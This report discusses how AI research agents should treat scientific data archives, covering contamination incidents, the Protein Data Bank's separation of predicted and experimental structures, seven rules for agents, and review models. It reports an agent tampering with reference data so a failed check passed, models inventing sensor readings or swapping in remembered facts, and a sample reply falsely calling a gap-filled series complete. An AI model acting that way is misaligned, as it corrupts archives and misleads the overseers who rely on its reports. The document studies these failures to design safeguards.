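A researcher can have an agent fill gaps in a data file and then upload it from a personal account. The archive could not then limit the agent's permissions, test it on hidden readings or later search for everything it wrote. Very fast entries might look suspicious, but people also import large files at once, and an agent can easily slow down.

A strict audit only for declared agents would make this worse, because honest researchers would face weeks of delay while others avoided the audit by not declaring their agents. The automatic checks and the sampling should therefore apply to every large submission, since they can find bad records without knowing who or what produced them. If a declared agent's version had already passed the hidden-reading test, the archive could take a smaller sample and release the data sooner, which would give researchers a reason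 to declare it.

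## How an AI research assistant should behave towards an archive

An audit finds errors after an agent has submitted them. The incidents in the earlier sections suggest how an agent could leave fewer errors for curators to find.

### Eight cases compared

| Record | Who or what altered or mislabelled it | Did the original survive? | Was the change marked? | How it came to light | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
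| Oriole photograph on iNaturalist | AI image tool, at the photographer's request | Not on the site | No | Staff rechecked the record | The site hid the image |
| Disease labels in scBaseCount | AI agent | Yes, in the Sequence Read Archive | Only in the documentation | The developers reported it | A warning to users |
| Enzyme names | Conventional software that copied labels | Yes, the sequences | Partly, by evidence codes | Comparison with well-studied enzymes, and laboratory tests | Rare: 4 of 111 wrong labels had changed at a later check |
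| Gene symbols turned into dates | Excel | Only if the row had another identifier | No | Surveys of published files | New symbols for 27 genes, which left old files as they were |
| Asteroid 2018 CN41 | An amateur's submission and the Minor Planet Center's checks | Yes, the measured positions | No | The amateur had doubts and asked other observers | Public deletion in less than 17 hours |
| Low ozone readings over Antarctica | NASA's software, which flagged them but did not delete them | Yes | Yes | The number of flags jumped | New calculation from the stored measurements |
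| LIGO signal of 5 June 2007 | Scientists who moved the detector's mirrors | No | Not in the public list | A new search, then internal recordings | Added to the list in 2026 |
| Readings for an empty sensor file | AI agent, in a test | There were no readings | No | Researchers read the logs | None needed, as nothing reached an archive |

AI caused two of the seven cases that occurred outside tests. Of those seven, only scBaseCount involved an agent, and the agent wrote to a separate collection. No agent put false values into a public observation archive in any of the eight cases.

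The asteroid and ozone repairs both started from measurements that had survived. Flags alerted NASA's team, but in the other cases somebody had to become suspicious or go looking. Nobody has a reason to check an altered record if it is unmarked and the original is gone. The table can include only cases that people found, so it probably makes contamination seem easier to find than it is.

### How the Protein Data Bank separated predictions from measurements

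Archives have three ways of handling content that nobody observed. They can exclude it, as GenBank does with sequences that have no physical counterpart. They can label it, as Canada's temperature record does with the letter I. Or they can store it separately, as Arc Institute does with scBaseCount. The Protein Data Bank (PDB) and its partners have combined all three.

The PDB, founded in 1971, is the worldwide archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins, DNA and RNA. Researchers determine these structures by experiment, for example by passing X-rays through a protein crystal, or predict them by computer. For decades the PDB accepted both kinds. *Outcome of a Workshop on Archiving Structural Models of Biological Macromolecules* (Berman, Burley and colleagues, 2006) called the PDB's policy on predictions ambiguous and noted that the archive had never had a clear way to validate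 them. On 1 July 2002 the PDB moved the predictions out of the main archive, according to *Access to Legacy Theoretical Models*, a help page from RCSB PDB, the archive's American data centre. People can still download them, but the archive's statistics leave them out.

In November 2005, experimentalists and modellers met at Rutgers University in New Jersey to settle the PDB's policy on predicted structures. Predictions based on the known structure of a similar protein already far outnumbered experimental structures. The line between the two was hard to draw, because every experimental structure is to some extent a model fitted to measurements. The participants agreed unanimously that the PDB should hold only structures "substantially determined by experimental measurements", which included known structures fitted into electron microscope images. They wanted predictions made public elsewhere,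 each with an estimate of its accuracy, but did not agree on how to assess accuracy. The archive's managers announced the rule on 15 August 2006 and applied it from 15 October (wwPDB, *2006 News*, 2006).

The new archive for predictions took much longer. ModelArchive, run from Basel, began accepting deposits in 2013. Tauriello, Waterhouse and colleagues write in their paper *ModelArchive* (2025) that, without such an archive, predictions ended up scattered, in incompatible formats and without essential information. The archive took in 1,373 old predictions from the PDB and had 618,491 models by the end of 2024.

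ModelArchive takes only models made without experimental input. Depositors must describe the molecule, document the software, steps and input data, and estimate the model's accuracy. Staff return a deposit if information is missing or the sequence does not match its stated source. They do not reject models for low confidence, so users have to read the accuracy estimates. Another archive, PDB-IHM, takes structures that combine several kinds of experimental data with computation. The AlphaFold database has more than 200 million predictions, all from Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, and does not accept outside deposits.

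In 2022 the American data centre, RCSB PDB, began showing predictions beside experimental structures on its website (Burley, Bhikadiya and colleagues, 2022, *RCSB Protein Data Bank (RCSB.org)*). The criteria for entering the archive did not change. A search returns only experimental structures unless the user moves a slider to include predictions. According to RCSB PDB, a dark-blue flask marks each experimental structure and a cyan computer marks each prediction, which also has a confidence score. The archive holds more than 250,000 experimental structures, and the website includes more than a million predictions (Rose, Brown and colleagues, 2026, *RCSB protein data Bank*).

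Displaying predictions alongside experimental structures can still blur the distinction between what the website shows and what the archive holds. Pop and colleagues write that the RCSB Protein Data Bank "contains" five times as many AlphaFold predictions as experimental structures, which is true of the website but not of the archive.

Keeping predictions in a separate archive also protects the data used to train prediction programs. Burley and colleagues credit the PDB's experimental structures with making AI prediction possible. If AlphaFold's 200 million predictions were in the same archive, they would outnumber the experimental structures by about 800 to 1. A researcher who forgot to filter them out would train a new program almost entirely on AlphaFold's predictions.

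### When to exclude, label or separate

Excluding content makes sense when nobody can undo the changes made to it. For example, once retouching has turned an oriole into a blackbird, a user cannot recover the oriole from the picture. eBird bars AI-altered media partly because the tools give so little information about what they changed. But excluding a picture can also mean losing a real sighting, so curators should tell contributors what they will accept instead, such as the unedited photograph.

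Labelling estimates suits a series that people need to be complete, such as the half-hourly carbon readings behind a forest's yearly total. Each estimate has to be a separate value that a program can drop. Labels fail when software ignores them or when someone copies the values without them, and the damage is greater if most of the values are estimates.

Keeping estimates in a separate archive works best when they outnumber observations or when better methods will soon replace them. ModelArchive can add an improved model of a protein without changing the measured structure. But a second archive needs its own staff and money. If an archive excludes predictions before another is ready to take them, they may have nowhere to go, as happened between 2006 and 2013.

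An agent that has to decide for itself where to put its estimates should keep them in a separate file. If they turn out to be bad, a curator can withdraw that file without searching the main one. If the archive wants estimates in the main file, the agent should label them there.

### Seven rules for the agent

A researcher could put these rules in an agent's instructions, although nobody has tested them as a set.

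1. Keep the original. The agent works on a copy and never writes over a measured value, even one that looks impossible. NASA's team could recalculate the low ozone values because it still had the original measurements.
2. Mark every estimate beside the value itself. A warning in the documentation, like the one about scBaseCount's disease labels, does not reach a program that reads only the data. If the archive has no suitable code, as in NOAA's daily file, the agent puts the estimate in a separate file.
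3. Report a gap when no sound estimate exists. For an estimate to be sound, the agent must be able to name the measurements behind it, describe the method, and give the method's error on known values that it had hidden. The 2,400 rows that Claude reported for an empty sensor file met none of these conditions.
4. Never enter a remembered fact as an observation. In the film test, models replaced the director named in the table with the one they remembered. An agent that remembers something different should flag the value instead.
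5. Name the model and version. CIViC's curators, who do not collect this information, could not list the entries to recheck if one model proved unreliable. The agent's software should record the name automatically.
6. Propose changes instead of overwriting. The agent submits the old value, the new value and the reason, and the archive applies the change only after approval. The agent must also leave alone any material used to check its work. *Agentic Biomedical Curation*, a paper about a disease database, reports that an agent told to resolve a failed check tampered with the reference material, and the check then passed.
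7. Stop when the archive's rule is unclear. An agent should ask GenBank's curators, for example, before it deposits a sequence from DNA that a laboratory built to a model's design. The conditions do not mention AI, and the curators may have no other way of learning where the design came from.

Ordinary software can enforce some of these rules through permissions, submission checks and logs. The rules about reporting gaps, ignoring remembered facts and stopping when unsure are harder to enforce because they depend on the agent's judgement. In the missing-data and film tests, changing the instructions did not stop every model from inventing data or replacing directors, so curators need to test whether an agent follows these rules.

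### "Fill the missing months and upload"

Suppose a researcher gives an agent a station's monthly temperatures, with three months missing, and asks it to "fill the missing months and upload". Four neighbouring stations have readings for February 2019 and July 2021. None has any for January 2023, when a storm cut the power to all of them. A bad response would be:

> Done. I filled the three missing months and uploaded the series. The record is now complete.

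A good response would be:

> I have not uploaded anything yet. I estimated the missing temperatures for February 2019 and July 2021 from four neighbouring stations. When I hid 40 known months and estimated them the same way, the typical error was 0.6 °C. I left January 2023 empty because none of those stations has a reading for it. Your original file is unchanged. The two estimates are flagged in a separate file, which also lists the stations, the program and my model version. The archive's guide explains how to flag estimates but not whether contributors may submit them. Should I ask the curator, or upload the original series with its gaps?

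| Month | Original file | Archive after the bad response | Separate file after the good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Missing | 3.4 °C | 3.4 °C, estimated, typical error 0.6 °C |
| July 2021 | Missing | 18.9 °C | 18.9 °C, estimated, typical error 0.6 °C |
| January 2023 | Missing | 2.1 °C | No estimate |

Both agents calculated the same values for February and July, but the bad response makes those values look like readings. The 2.1 °C for January came from the model's general knowledge of winters in the region, but a month with a severe storm may have been unusual.

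Even the good response leaves the researcher without the upload they asked for. If an agent stopped to ask about every file, people would soon switch to a less careful agent. An agent should therefore ask only when the rule is unclear. If the guide let contributors send flagged estimates to a staging area, the agent should upload both files there and report what it did.

### Whether a person must approve every record

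Someone or something still has to decide whether to accept an agent's proposals. At CIViC, the database of cancer mutations, a human expert must approve every item. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, expect agents to do much more of this work. Under their two-year roadmap for laboratories where AI agents plan experiments and robots carry them out, agents would also curate and validate the results, including "data that humans never inspect".

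The best argument for CIViC's rule is that deciding whether a paper supports a claim about a mutation takes expert judgement, and under the rule someone can explain the decision if the claim is wrong. CIViC's leaders themselves used AI to write a first draft of the policy, which they then corrected and extended.

The main drawback of human review is the time it takes. One person would need about six working years to check ModelArchive's 618,491 models, even at one minute each. An overloaded reviewer may also stop reading carefully. *Agentic Biomedical Curation* warns that human approval "in practice degrades to rubber-stamping". Curators can test for this by planting errors for reviewers to catch.

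The roadmap's best argument is that people cannot keep up with some instruments. The largest facilities produce exabytes of data a year (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes), and at some detectors machine-learning filters decide within microseconds which events to keep. No person could approve these decisions one by one, though the filters are not language-model agents. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also want software to record the conditions of a measurement as it happens, since reconstructing them later is less reliable. They acknowledge that no agents can yet do this curation as the data arrive.

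The main drawback of this approach is that errors can spread before anyone sees them. A signal that a filter discards cannot be recovered, so Ferreira da Silva and colleagues want a record of what the software removed and why. They also discuss the autonomous materials laboratory whose *Nature* paper needed a correction. The paper had reported dozens of new compounds, but later analysis found that many were ordered versions of known, disordered materials. These errors could have happened even with the robots working properly, because the software's analysis of the crystal structures fell short of what a human expert would accept, and one compound had leaked from the training data.

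*Agentic Biomedical Curation* proposes a middle course, already in use for a database of more than 1,600 diseases. People write the rules, agents draft the entries, and fixed programs check them. The first checks the structure of each entry. The second compares every medical term with a standard vocabulary, and would reject an entry that labels the code for "muscle weakness" as "hypotonia". The third requires each quotation to appear word for word in the stored text of its source. A failed check blocks the change, but some changes that pass can enter the database without a person's approval.

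These checks would also suit an archive of measurements, where software can compare a copied value with its source. But they accept a genuine quotation from an irrelevant article, which is the kind of mistake a CIViC editor is supposed to catch. The paper includes a plan for measuring how many errors the checks catch.

### Who answers for an error

Responsibility is clearest at CIViC, where the contributor is accountable for the content, whatever tool helped write it, and an expert approves each entry. This works only if the expert has time to read the entry.

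The roadmap does not yet settle who would be accountable. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe accountability as diffuse when agents work across several institutions, and they schedule work on agents' identities and governance for the second year. An earlier version, *A Grassroots Network and Community Roadmap for Interconnected Autonomous Science Laboratories* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2025), warned that people often overlook liability for failures that cross institutions. For the disease database's automatic checks, responsibility would most naturally fall on the people who wrote them and allowed changes to enter without review.

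The 2026 roadmap is less opposed to human approval than it first appears. It says people should be able to override agents, and that an agent should get more freedom only as evidence of its reliability accumulates. How much freedom it gets should depend on the cost, risk and reversibility of its actions.

By that standard, CIViC is right to approve each entry, because a wrong one could influence research on treatment and no program can reliably detect it. A climate archive could approve gap-filled temperatures in batches after checking a sample, if it kept the originals and could withdraw the estimates. A detector's filter is a harder case, because it discards data permanently and too quickly for anyone to approve each decision. People would have to test the filter beforehand and keep a random sample of what it discards.

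A named person should answer for the result in all of these cases. The researcher who uses an agent should be responsible for what it submits, as Zenodo already requires of depositors, and the curator should be responsible for deciding to release it. If nobody will take responsibility for a batch, the curator should leave it in the staging area.
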